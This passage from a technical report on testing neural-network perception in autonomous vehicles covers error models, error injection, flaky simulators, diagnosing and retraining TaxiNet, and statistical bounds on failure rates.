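Engineers can add more imaginary classifiers, such as one that is right until a chosen moment and wrong afterwards, or one that changes its answer every few images. They can also leave out the always-wrong classifier and treat every start that passes with perfect perception as uncertain. Dreossi and colleagues mention this simpler version of the method, which requires more image tests but does not depend on the assumption.

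Both versions have other weaknesses. The edge of the region is approximate because the simulator only samples starting points. Someone also has to define which picture belongs to which distance, as the testers did by hand in the radar example.

### Perception error models

Real perception components are sometimes wrong, and a perception error model imitates their mistakes statistically. It takes the true list of objects from the simulator and returns a list that the component might have produced, with some objects missing and others in the wrong place. The driving software reacts to this altered list, so the simulation doesn't need to generate images or run the perception network. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed such models because generating realistic sensor signals takes a lot of computation.

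Piazzoni and colleagues built a perception error model from real data. They ran the 1,000 street scenes of nuScenes through the perception software of Baidu's Apollo and compared its output with the human labels. They divided the car's surroundings into zones 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, and distinguished four levels of visibility in each zone. The model has seven numbers for each combination of zone and visibility level. Two define a Markov chain, which gives the probability that the software detects an object, given whether it detected that object a moment earlier. The other five describe a normal distribution of errors in distance and direction. Some zones contain few recorded objects, so the fitting procedure draws their values towards those of neighbouring zones.

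The model uses a Markov chain because components with the same detection rate can behave very differently. Suppose two components each miss a pedestrian in 10 per cent of images. Component A's misses are independent from image to image, while in component B a miss is followed by another miss 90 per cent of the time. In the braking example, missing the pedestrian in each of the first 13 images is enough to violate the 5-metre requirement. The probability of this is 0.1¹³, or one in ten trillion, for A and 0.1 × 0.9¹², or about one in 35, for B.

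Piazzoni and colleagues fitted separate models for a camera alone, for lidar alone and for all sensors together, and ran each 500 times in three simulated scenarios. In one, a pedestrian walked in front of the car on a straight road. The car came within a metre of her in 99.2 per cent of runs with the camera model and in none with the other two. The camera model detected her about as often as the others, so comparing detection rates would not have revealed the problem. The camera model's position errors were so large that the driving software failed to predict the collision.

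Adding a slower vehicle ahead of the car reduced the figure for the camera model to 59.0 per cent, because the car drove more slowly behind it. The error model was the same in both scenarios.

These results have limits, because an error model reproduces only the conditions that its builders separated. If they did not record the colour of pedestrians' coats, the model gives a pedestrian in a black coat the average miss rate. The nuScenes labels are also half a second apart, so the 13 misses in the braking example, which last 0.43 seconds, could all fall between two labels.

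Piazzoni and colleagues say that an error model is valid only if the vehicle behaves as it would with the real component. Engineers would need physical tests to check this for a model fitted to real data. The easier check, which Piazzoni and colleagues consider less effective, is to confirm that the model's errors have the right size and distribution. Engineers also use error models to estimate how often rare failures occur, because the models run quickly.

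### Injecting errors on purpose

An error model needs data from a particular component, but engineers can also inject errors they choose themselves to find out which kinds the vehicle tolerates. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), using a simulated crossing without traffic lights. Their car had to find a gap between five vehicles that had the right of way and travelled at up to 54 km/h. They injected six types of error, which they call hallucinations, into the information passed from perception to control.

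They ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them. The runs with errors covered 200 combinations of error type, setting, probability (from 1 to 50 per cent) and persistence. The table gives the odds of a collision relative to the runs without injected errors. The odds in those runs were about 0.01, so an odds ratio of 5 means roughly 5 collisions for every 100 runs without a collision.

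| Injected error | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| Positions rotated around the car | 2.52 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 |
| Delayed information | 1.81 |
| Wrong distances | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

For all types together, the ratio was 3.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.51 to 3.85.

This ranking depends heavily on the settings. Rotating the positions by 25 degrees to the right gave a ratio of 7.23, while rotating them to the left had no significant effect at any angle, probably because all the traffic came from one side. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. With longer delays and smaller blind regions, the ranking might be different.

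When the injected error hid or invented the third vehicle in the row, the odds of a collision fell to 0.24 times the baseline. This error may have prevented some collisions, but with 17 settings compared, one such result (p = 0.014) could be due to chance.

Permanent errors had an odds ratio of 3.86 and intermittent errors 2.34, but the two categories are not directly comparable. The program decided whether to inject an intermittent error in every cycle of about 15 milliseconds, but decided only once per run whether to inject a permanent one. It used probabilities of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent equally often, so only about 18 per cent of the "permanent" runs contained an error. The collisions must have been concentrated in those runs, so a lasting error was probably much more dangerous at this crossing than the ratio of 3.86 suggests.

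The reported distances are hard to reconcile with the 82 per cent figure, however. Nascimento and colleagues report that the car's smallest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 metres without injected errors and 1.73 metres less in the permanent runs. If 82 per cent of the permanent runs were no different from the baseline, the rest would have had to come 9.5 metres closer on average, which is more than the baseline distance itself. Something besides the injected errors must have differed between the two groups.

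The distance results are therefore hard to interpret. Although the collision figures use the same baseline, they are more convincing because the odds of a collision rose steadily with the probability of an error, from no significant change at 1 and 5 per cent to 8.53 times the baseline at 50 per cent. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many errors the program activated. They also say that the effect sizes apply only to the scenario and the simplified controller they tested.

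### When open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree

All the methods so far simulate the vehicle's reaction. Open-loop tests, which don't, are much easier to run, but they often give different results for networks that steer. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested two steering networks both ways in 50 random scenarios. The two kinds of test disagreed in 44 per cent of scenarios for one network and 34 per cent for the other, and in every disagreement the open-loop test gave the network the better result.

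Open-loop tests can miss failures that closed-loop tests reveal, because steering errors add up. A heading error of one degree at 15 metres per second moves a car 26 centimetres sideways every second. In an open-loop test, the next image still comes from the original path, so earlier errors don't affect it. In a closed-loop test, the next image comes from the wrong position and may look unlike anything in the training data. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study, found that large open-loop errors always led to severe violations in closed-loop tests, but that many violations occurred without them, so passing an open-loop test was not good evidence that a network would pass a closed-loop one.

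Offline scores seem to predict driving performance better for object detectors. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) connected 16 lidar detectors to the same planning software and let each drive 36 routes in CARLA. Average precision had a correlation of 0.81 with the driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Its correlation with the number of collisions was 0.90 in magnitude, rising to 0.96 when the researchers gave nearby objects more weight. Computing the scores took about four minutes per detector, compared with three days for the driving.

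This is the best evidence here that open-loop scores can be useful, but the scores were computed from recordings of the same drives whose outcomes they were supposed to predict. Scores from a fixed collection of images would probably predict those outcomes less well. The 16 detectors were also only eight designs, each at two stages of training, and all were used with the same planner. A high correlation across detectors helps an engineer choose between them but does not establish that the chosen one is safe.

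Schreier and colleagues also tested scores that compare the path planned from the detector's output with the path planned from the true objects. These scores did worse, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.78, even though they ignore errors that don't affect the plan.

The choice of score matters even more for systems in which a network plans the path itself. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for such systems. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the reference path in the test data was not significantly correlated with the closed-loop driving score. (The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the values in its table give −0.14.) A newer open-loop score, which checks the planned path for collisions, lane departures and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score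 across eight systems.

Even so, SafeDrive, which had the best collision-avoidance scores, ranked third in the open-loop test and fifth in the closed-loop one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, because the closed-loop score penalises slow driving. A low closed-loop score is therefore weak evidence that a system is unsafe. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 versions of one driving network and found that those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. This may be because the other cars in the open-loop test followed their recorded paths and did not react.

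### From the vehicle's requirement to the component's

Open-loop tests would be more useful if engineers knew which errors to count. They can work this out from the requirement on the vehicle. In the braking example, the pedestrian is 30 metres away when she comes into view. At a speed of v metres per second, the car covers v/30 metres per image and needs v²/12 metres to stop. If the network misses her in the first n images, the car keeps its 5 metres only if

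30 − n·v/30 − v²/12 > 5.

| Speed | Misses allowed in a row | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 39 | 1.3 s |
| 50 km/h | 19 | 0.63 s |
| 54 km/h | 12 | 0.4 s |
| 60 km/h | 3 | 0.1 s |

The earlier requirement to report a pedestrian within 0.3 seconds is therefore sufficient up to about 56 km/h. But the system's operational design domain extends to 60 km/h, where the system must report the pedestrian within about 0.1 seconds. An engineer could tighten the requirement, lower the permitted speed or fit better brakes.

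A test on recorded images can now count the longest series of misses and compare it with the limit for that speed.

A table with a separate limit for each kind of error is not enough when several kinds occur together. Suppose the car travels at 54 km/h and brakes once the reported distance falls to 30 metres, but the component overestimates the distance by 3 metres. Braking then begins at a true distance of 27 metres. If the network misses the pedestrian in the six images between 30 and 27 metres, nothing changes, because the car would not have braked there anyway. If it misses her in the next six images, braking begins at 24 metres, and one more miss violates the requirement.

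In *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Singh, Hari and colleagues propose deriving limits for whole sequences of errors. For each scenario, a program adds errors to the true positions at every time step and records whether the vehicle stays safe. The boundary between safe and unsafe sequences, which they call the safe contour, becomes the requirement on perception and localisation. To choose the errors, engineers can use guidewords from industrial hazard analysis, such as *more*, *less*, *early*, *late* and *no*. For a pedestrian's distance, these might mean an overestimate, an underestimate, a report that comes too early, one that comes too late, and a missed detection.

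Finding the errors that cause a failure is difficult because there are so many possible sequences of errors. Ten seconds at 30 images a second, with an error in two coordinates of one object in each image, gives 600 values to vary. Singh and colleagues suggest considering only objects that could collide with the vehicle, excluding physically impossible errors, and using a simplified simulator that runs a ten-second scenario in a few milliseconds. They present no experiments, so it is unclear how well this works for a complete vehicle.

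A limit derived in this way also depends on every assumption in the simulation. If the real brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second instead of 6, the car needs 22.5 metres to stop from 54 km/h, and the number of misses it can have and still stop in time falls from 12 to 4.

### When one network turns images into driving

These methods depend on a point in the software where a list of objects passes from perception to planning. An end-to-end system has no such point because a single network turns images into a path or steering commands. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that engineers usually evaluate the modules of a conventional system separately on benchmark datasets. They have to evaluate a single network by how it drives. The survey cites an experiment with 45 driving models in which even the best open-loop scores only loosely predicted closed-loop performance.

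Compositional falsification loses most of its value for end-to-end networks because there is no list of objects to replace with a perfect one. The nearest equivalent of always-wrong perception would be a network that gives the worst possible command at every moment. Such a network could crash from almost any start, so the region of uncertainty would cover nearly everything. Some end-to-end networks also output the objects they detect, but a correct output doesn't prove that the network used it to drive.

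Requirements on the vehicle's motion still apply, and so do the search methods that use only the score of a run. To find out whether a collision involves perception, engineers can change the scene instead of the object list, for example by rendering the same street with and without the pedestrian. If the car drives identically in both and hits her, the network failed to respond to her. If it slows down for her but still hits her, engineers can't tell from the comparison whether the network got her distance wrong or braked too gently.

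## Diagnosing failures, repairing the component and testing again

When a search finds a counterexample, engineers have a list of parameter values and a recording of one bad run. They don't yet know why the car failed, or whether it would fail again in the same scene. A thorough investigation has seven steps:

1. Run the scene again several times.
2. Check that the simulator drew and labelled the scene correctly.
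3. Change one parameter at a time to find out which ones the failure depends on.
4. Group failures that share those conditions.
5. Determine whether the perception component, the planner or the requirement is at fault.
6. Repair that part.
7. Test the whole system again, on new scenes as well as the old ones.

### The same scene, ten times

Many simulators give different results when they repeat the same scene with the same software. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, suggest several causes. A simulator does many calculations in parallel, and they can finish in a different order each time. Because computers round decimal numbers, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Some simulators also schedule events by the computer's own clock, so a slow computer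 changes the run. A tiny difference in a car's position can then determine whether it crosses a junction before or after another car.

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though neither the test nor the software has changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how common flaky tests are in five combinations of a simulator and a driving system. They generated 1,000 random tests for each combination (100 for the slowest, Transfuser) and ran every test ten times. The table gives the share of tests whose verdict changed at least once.

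| Simulator and driving system | Stay in lane | Keep away from vehicles | Keep away from static objects | Reach destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot (separate modules) | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty road | 1% | – | – | – |

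Running each test only once misses many failures. With BeamNG's built-in driver, 240 tests violated the lane requirement when each ran once, and 669 did so at least once in ten runs. The results for CARLA's built-in controller are less reliable because the reported figures are inconsistent. In ten runs, 645 tests violated the requirement to keep away from other vehicles, but only 66 tests changed their verdict. About 580 tests must have failed every time, yet single runs reportedly found no failures.

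Some testers discard flaky tests, as *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) did with 1 to 5 per cent of its cases. This can throw away real failures. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 tests with varying scores and found that the simulation broke the laws of physics in only one, where the streets disappeared from under the car. In 11 others, vehicles became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. The remaining 28 showed ordinary driving with different outcomes.

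Osikowicz and colleagues ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each and found that the number of traffic violations varied between runs in 40 of them. At one four-way stop, the test car crossed safely in one run, collided with another car in a second and got stuck in a third. A simpler simulator, MetaDrive, gave identical results in all 200 scenarios tested. The study used an old version of CARLA, and CARLA's developers claim that later releases are more repeatable.

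Flaky tests can make a useless repair look successful. If a car fails in 30 per cent of the runs of a scene, a repair that changes nothing has a 70 per cent chance of passing a single retest, but only a 3 per cent chance of passing ten in a row. A search makes this worse, because it runs each of thousands of scenes once and keeps those that happened to fail. Many of them will pass the next time without any repair.

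### From a failing run to a cause

If the failure recurs, engineers should watch the recording before they look for a fault in the network. In the CARLA scenario with the most variable results, the car drove through a street barrier in every run because of a software bug, and the simulated collision sensor reported zero to five collisions. *DriveFuzz* (2022), a tool that searches for driving failures, found 33 new bugs, some of them in the simulators. Engineers also need to compare the image with its label, since a pedestrian counted as missed may be invisible in the fog.

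Engineers can then vary the conditions one at a time to see which ones matter. In the two-parameter search, the car failed with the sun at 7.5 degrees and a coat brightness of 37.5. If engineers change only the coat, the failure disappears below a brightness of 32.5 and above 47.5. If they change only the sun, it disappears above 12.5 degrees. The failure therefore requires both a low sun and a coat about as bright as the road. Changing one condition at a time can mislead when either of two conditions is enough to cause a miss. If the lens is dirty and the sun also shines into it, cleaning only the lens or moving only the sun may change nothing. Engineers have to change both to see that they matter.

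When a scene contains many objects, engineers can use delta debugging, in which a program removes parts of a failing test and keeps each removal after which the test still fails. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) addresses tests whose outcome varies between runs. If such a test happens to pass once after a harmless parked car is removed, the car could look like the cause of the failure.

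Engineers can group similar failures by plotting the score against each parameter, or by running a clustering program if there are too many to plot. Counterexamples that share a low sun and a grey coat probably need only one repair.

To find the faulty part, engineers can replace the network's output with the ground truth, as in the first step of compositional falsification, and run the scene again. If the car still fails, the cause is the planner, the controller or a requirement that no car could meet. If the car passes, perception errors were necessary for the original failure, although changing the planner or controller might also prevent the failure.

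*ROCAS* (2024) automates part of this work by rerunning an accident with changes to the scene and the software's settings. It attributed one collision involving Baidu's Apollo to perception after shifting the other car's position slightly, and others to planning settings such as the distance at which the car yields. This method needs a scene that a simulator can replay, so *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) proposes a diagnosis that uses only the recording of an incident. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) presents a tool that traces a fault to a module and then to the faulty code. However, a neural network usually has no faulty line to correct, so engineers have to retrain it.

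### TaxiNet

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) carried out nearly all of these steps on TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system. Its neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the runway's centreline and the angle between its heading and that line. A hand-written controller uses these two estimates to steer. The flight simulator X-Plane supplied the images and the aircraft's motion, and VerifAI ran the tests.

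Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many tests started up to 8 metres away from it, however, and would have violated this requirement immediately. For those tests, Fremont and colleagues used a weaker one:

◇[0, 10] □(distance from centreline ≤ 1.5)

The aircraft has to come within 1.5 metres during the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The starting positions and angles were chosen so that this was always possible.

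The testers did not initially know which images Boeing had used for training, so they could not target gaps in the training data, but random sampling was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2 per cent, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

Plots of the score against each parameter revealed several problems. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, which the testers attributed to dim light. It also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres from the beginning. The airport map shows that another runway crosses there, and in the simulated images the crossing hid the centreline and edge markings.

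The third problem was harder to explain and turned out to be caused by the aircraft's own shadow. TaxiNet did very well at noon but badly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. The testers compared images from different times and saw that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make it much fainter. To test whether the shadow was responsible, they varied only the time of day under a clear sky, once with shadows and once with them switched off in X-Plane. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the plots, because the time of day also changes the brightness and colour of the image.

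Finally, they reran the failed scenes but gave the controller the true position and angle. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so none of these failures would have happened without the network's errors.

### Retraining TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions of the network on different images. They kept the number of images and the training settings the same, so any improvement had to come from the choice of images or from chance.

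| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes from the test program | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came with the network in the second row, before the testers had aimed the training at a particular failure. That network's performance no longer depended on the time of day or the clouds, but it still failed at the crossing. For the last version, the testers took half of the training images, instead of a fifth, from the part of the runway around the crossing. The aircraft then rarely left the runway there, although it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. Along the rest of the runway, this version did worse than the other two retrained versions.

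In a further experiment, Fremont and colleagues took the network in the second row and continued its training with 20 per cent more images. When the extra images were ordinary random scenes, the success rate rose from 82 to 85 per cent. When they came from conditions that a search had associated with failure, it stayed at 82 per cent. When they all came from the crossing, it fell to 73 per cent, even though the testers had diagnosed a real fault there.

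The comparison with random images makes this experiment informative. If the testers had added only the images from the failure search to the original training set, they could easily have credited the diagnosis with a gain that any new images would have produced.

Even the best version failed in 14 per cent of runs, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system. TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy. The before-and-after comparison also favours the retrained networks, because the same Scenic program generated both their training images and the tests. The test scenes were new, but they had the same airport, graphics and ranges for all six parameters as the training images.

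### Training on the errors that matter

The TaxiNet team chose extra images from places where the network performed badly. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) instead choose situations where a perception error would have serious consequences. They start with a simple, image-free model of the vehicle, its controller and the likely perception errors. From this they compute a risk function ρ(s, ε), which estimates the future cost if perception makes error ε in situation s. Engineers can average that cost over all outcomes or, to be more cautious, over only the worst ones.

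The weight of a situation is the highest risk that any error could cause there, minus the risk with no error:

w(s) = max ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0), with the maximum taken over all errors ε.

In the braking example at 54 km/h, detecting a pedestrian 80 metres ahead has a low weight because the network will have many more chances to detect her. Detecting one who appears 15 metres ahead has a weight of zero if the cost function only records whether the car violates the 5-metre requirement, because the car violates it either way. The weight is high at 24 metres, where a single miss determines whether the car violates the requirement. If the cost function measured the speed of impact instead, detecting the pedestrian at 15 metres would matter too.

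Engineers can generate more training images where w is high. They can also add the risk to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, so that the network learns to make harmless errors rather than dangerous ones. Corso and colleagues illustrate this with a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. When the pendulum leans to the right, the motor still pushes it back if the network overestimates the lean, but does nothing if the network estimates that the pendulum is upright. An ordinary loss penalizes these errors equally if they are the same size. With the risk added, the pendulum stayed up for an average of 492 time steps out of 500, compared with 234 without it. In a separate test with only 50 training examples, choosing them by weight raised the average from 152 steps to the full 500.

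In their main experiment, Corso and colleagues tested a camera that detects other aircraft so that an autopilot can avoid them. They simulated 1,000 encounters, all of which would have ended in a near mid-air collision (within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally) if the autopilot had done nothing. Generating training images by weight led to 33 per cent fewer near collisions than training on evenly distributed images. Adding the risk to the loss reduced near collisions only slightly, and using both methods reduced them by 37 per cent. Each method had three training runs, so the difference between 33 and 37 per cent is not strong evidence that adding the risk to the loss helps when the images are already generated by weight.

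Mistakes in the model that produces the weights carry over to the method. For example, Corso and colleagues assume that false alarms don't increase the risk of a collision. That is reasonable for their encounters but not for a car on a busy motorway, where braking for a pedestrian who isn't there can cause a rear-end collision. They also assume that the errors depend only on the current situation, which excludes software that combines several images over time. All the encounters were simulated and involved straight flight paths, and Corso and colleagues say that a system trained this way still needs separate safety testing.

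### Why old counterexamples stop counting

If engineers add 200 counterexamples from a search to the training images, the retrained network may pass all 200. That is almost no evidence of how it performs on other scenes, because a network that had memorised the 200 would pass them too. The old cases are still worth keeping, since failing one would show that the repair didn't work or that a later version had reintroduced the fault.

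Engineers can hold back some counterexamples for testing, but a random split is not enough. If the 200 scenes are near-copies of one another, each test scene will have a close match among the training scenes. It is better to hold back whole groups of similar failures and to run a new search on the retrained network, which may now fail on different scenes.

Engineers can use new scenes from the same generator to check whether the network has memorised particular scenes. To check whether it has learned peculiarities of the generator, such as the way shadows are drawn, they also need images from another simulator or from real cameras. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes running tests in more than one simulator and giving more weight to results on which they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if the simulators leave out the same things.

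A test set loses value even when engineers use it only to choose between networks. If 20 networks each fail in 5 per cent of scenes, their results on a test of 1,000 scenes will still differ by chance. If their errors are independent, the best network will fail in only about 3.7 per cent of the test scenes. An engineer who picks that network and reports its score will overstate its quality. A final test set that nobody has used for any earlier decision avoids this.

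### Does the improvement reach real images?

*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) searches a simulator for scenes that a network handles badly, and uses a second network to make the images look realistic. Retraining on these images improved accuracy more than the alternatives compared in the paper. Two studies from 2026 tested related methods on real images or real robots, but neither retrained a perception component on failures found by a search.

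*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) tested object detectors on real images from an area that its researchers had reconstructed in simulation. One detector, DETR3D, had an average precision of 40.0 per cent when trained on real images from other areas. Adding synthetic images, including some from the reconstruction, raised this to 51.0 per cent, slightly more than the 48.8 per cent the detector reached when trained only on real images from the target area. The score rose by about 9 points for objects 15 to 30 metres away and by 10 points for those at 30 to 50 metres, but hardly changed for closer ones. The synthetic images were meant to represent a place, so the experiment does not show whether images of known failures would work as well.

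*F4R* (2026) reconstructs situations in which a real robot failed at tabletop tasks and continues the robot's training in simulation. The robot then succeeded in 90.0 per cent of attempts in those situations, compared with 71.3 per cent after training on an hour of new human demonstrations. It also succeeded in 93.8 per cent of attempts in the original situations, so the repair apparently did not damage its other abilities. But F4R retrains the network that controls the robot's movements, so the improvement may not come from better perception.

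Before crediting synthetic images with an improvement, engineers should check that the old and new networks received the same amount of training. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) reports that earlier studies often trained first on synthetic images and then on real ones, which took twice as many passes through the data as training on real images alone. When the researchers doubled the real-only training to match, the benefit of the synthetic images became negligible. Synthetic images from their own method still helped when the amount of training was equal, even at under 2 per cent of the total.

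### Counting repairs

The number of faults engineers have repaired is a poor measure of how much safer a vehicle has become. It depends on how long they searched and how they grouped the failures, and faults can differ greatly in importance. Suppose testing reveals 100 faults. One causes a collision every million kilometres on average, and each of the other 99 causes one every billion kilometres. Repairing the 99 rare faults reduces the collision rate by 9 per cent, while repairing the common one reduces it by 91 per cent.

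A repair can also create new faults, as the extra crossing images probably did in TaxiNet. Listing "runway crossing" as repaired in a report would have made the change look like progress.

Comparing success rates before and after a repair avoids some of these problems, because new faults lower the rate. TaxiNet's success rate rose from 55 to 86 per cent, but these figures are averages over test conditions in which the aircraft was as likely to start 8 metres from the centreline as on it. If aircraft nearly always start close to the line, the improvement in ordinary use could be much larger or smaller.

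## Estimating how often perception will fail in use

Counterexamples from a directed search do not show how often perception will fail in use, because the search algorithm determines which scenes are run. In the Apollo tests with an oncoming car, 39 per cent of evenly spread runs violated the distance requirement, compared with 89 per cent of runs selected by the bandit method, although the software and scenario were the same. To estimate a failure rate, engineers also need to know how often the failing scenes occur in real use.

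### The probability of failure per scenario

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, start from the operational distribution, which gives the probability of each concrete scenario in real use. The probability of failure per scenario, θ, is the chance that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from this distribution:

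θ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is a concrete scenario, Op(x) is its probability density, and I(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in x and 0 otherwise. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or a violation of some other requirement. To count only perception failures, engineers can rerun the failed scenarios with the ground truth in place of the network's output and count those the vehicle then passes.

In the two-parameter search, the car failed in 2.9 per cent of the parameter space, always with the sun below 15 degrees. Scenes with the sun that low make up a quarter of the space, and the car fails in 11.7 per cent of them. Suppose the sun is below 15 degrees in 6 per cent of a taxi service's scenarios, and all coats and sun heights within those scenarios are equally likely. Then θ is 0.06 × 0.117, or 0.7 per cent. If the sun is that low in 60 per cent of the scenarios for a winter service in a northern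 city, θ is 7 per cent for the same network and car.

Engineers can estimate the operational distribution from recorded drives and traffic statistics. The estimates are worst for rare scenarios, which may appear in the recordings once or not at all.

### Random miles or chosen scenarios

In mile-based testing, a car simply drives, which amounts to sampling scenarios at random from the operational distribution. In scenario-based testing, engineers divide the operational design domain into groups, such as "pedestrian crosses at a junction", and run some scenarios from each group. Developers largely prefer scenario-based testing because ordinary miles are expensive and mostly uneventful.

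Zhao and colleagues compare how much risk remains after each kind of test if engineers repair what they find. In their simplest model, the car has one fault, which causes failures with probability q per scenario, and engineers remove it completely as soon as they see it. After t random scenarios, the expected failure probability is

q(1 − q)ᵗ.

In scenario-based testing, let dᵢ be the chance that a test in group i reveals the fault, and tᵢ the number of tests in that group. The fault goes unnoticed only if no test reveals it, so the expected failure probability is q times the product of (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ over all groups.

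Either random or scenario-based testing can be more likely to find a fault, depending on how common its scenarios are in real driving. Suppose q is 1 in 10,000, we can run 10,000 tests, and the fault shows up in only one of 100 groups of scenarios. Random testing misses it 37 per cent of the time. Scenario-based testing runs 100 tests on each group. If the faulty group makes up 0.1 per cent of real driving, perception must fail in a tenth of its scenarios, and scenario-based testing misses the fault only about once in 38,000 attempts. If the group makes up 10 per cent of driving, perception fails in only one in 1,000 of its scenarios, and scenario-based testing misses the fault 90 per cent of the time, because it runs most of its tests on groups without the fault.

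This example assumes that testers choose scenes within a group as often as they occur in real use. A good search algorithm would find the fault sooner, which favours scenario-based testing. The model also assumes perfect repairs, but retraining TaxiNet on extra images of the runway crossing showed that this assumption can be too optimistic.

Scenario-based testing also lacks a good rule for when to stop. Testers often stop when they reach a coverage target, such as including every pair of parameter values. But a car that passes tests with full coverage can still have almost any probability of failing in use. Zhao and colleagues argue that the decision to stop should depend on how much risk remains and how much the assessors will accept.

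The number of faults found is no better a guide, because many faults hardly ever cause a failure. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which E. Adams found that over 60 per cent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Random testing tends to find the faults that cause failures more often first. The rest still matter for a large fleet, since each 5,000-year bug would cause about two failures a year among 10,000 vehicles in constant operation.

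### What a run of successes supports

Suppose engineers draw n independent scenarios from the operational distribution and the car passes them all. If the car's failure probability is θ, the chance of this result is (1 − θ)ⁿ. For a θ of 1 in 1,000, the chance falls to 5 per cent at

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 scenarios without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. The number of failure-free scenarios needed is roughly 3 divided by the claimed rate, so a claim of less than 1 in 10 million needs about 30 million. The 95 per cent refers to the test procedure, which a car with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass at most one time in 20.

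Engineers have to choose the number of scenarios before testing. If they restart the count after every failure, even a car that fails once in 1,000 scenarios will eventually complete 3,000 in a row. If they plan to allow one failure, they need about 4,700 scenarios to support the same claim.

The scenarios also have to be independent. A ten-second video clip at 30 images a second contains 300 frames, but all of them show the same pedestrian in the same coat and the same light. If the network detects her in one frame, it will probably detect her in the next. Ten such clips contain 3,000 frames but provide only ten independent successes, even if the network succeeds on every clip. Ten successes support a failure rate below 26 per cent per clip, not the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent successes would support.

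Even a moderate correlation between frames causes this problem. An average over n frames is as precise as an average over n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent frames, where ρ is the correlation between any two of the n frames. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 frames are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. Clips from one drive can also share the same weather and dirt on the lens, so more clips from that drive may add little information.

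A simulator makes it practical to run 30 million scenarios. At 30 seconds each, they would take one computer about 28.5 years and 1,000 computers ten or eleven days. The resulting bound on the failure rate applies to simulated streets and to the operational distribution that the engineers assumed. Applying it to real streets requires evidence that the simulated and real failure rates agree. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure for this.

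### Driving until the numbers are large enough

Real driving avoids the simulator's errors, but collecting enough of it takes a very long time. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles fully autonomous vehicles would need to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used the 2013 rates for human drivers in the United States, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. All the figures in the table are for 95 per cent confidence.

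| Claim to demonstrate | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

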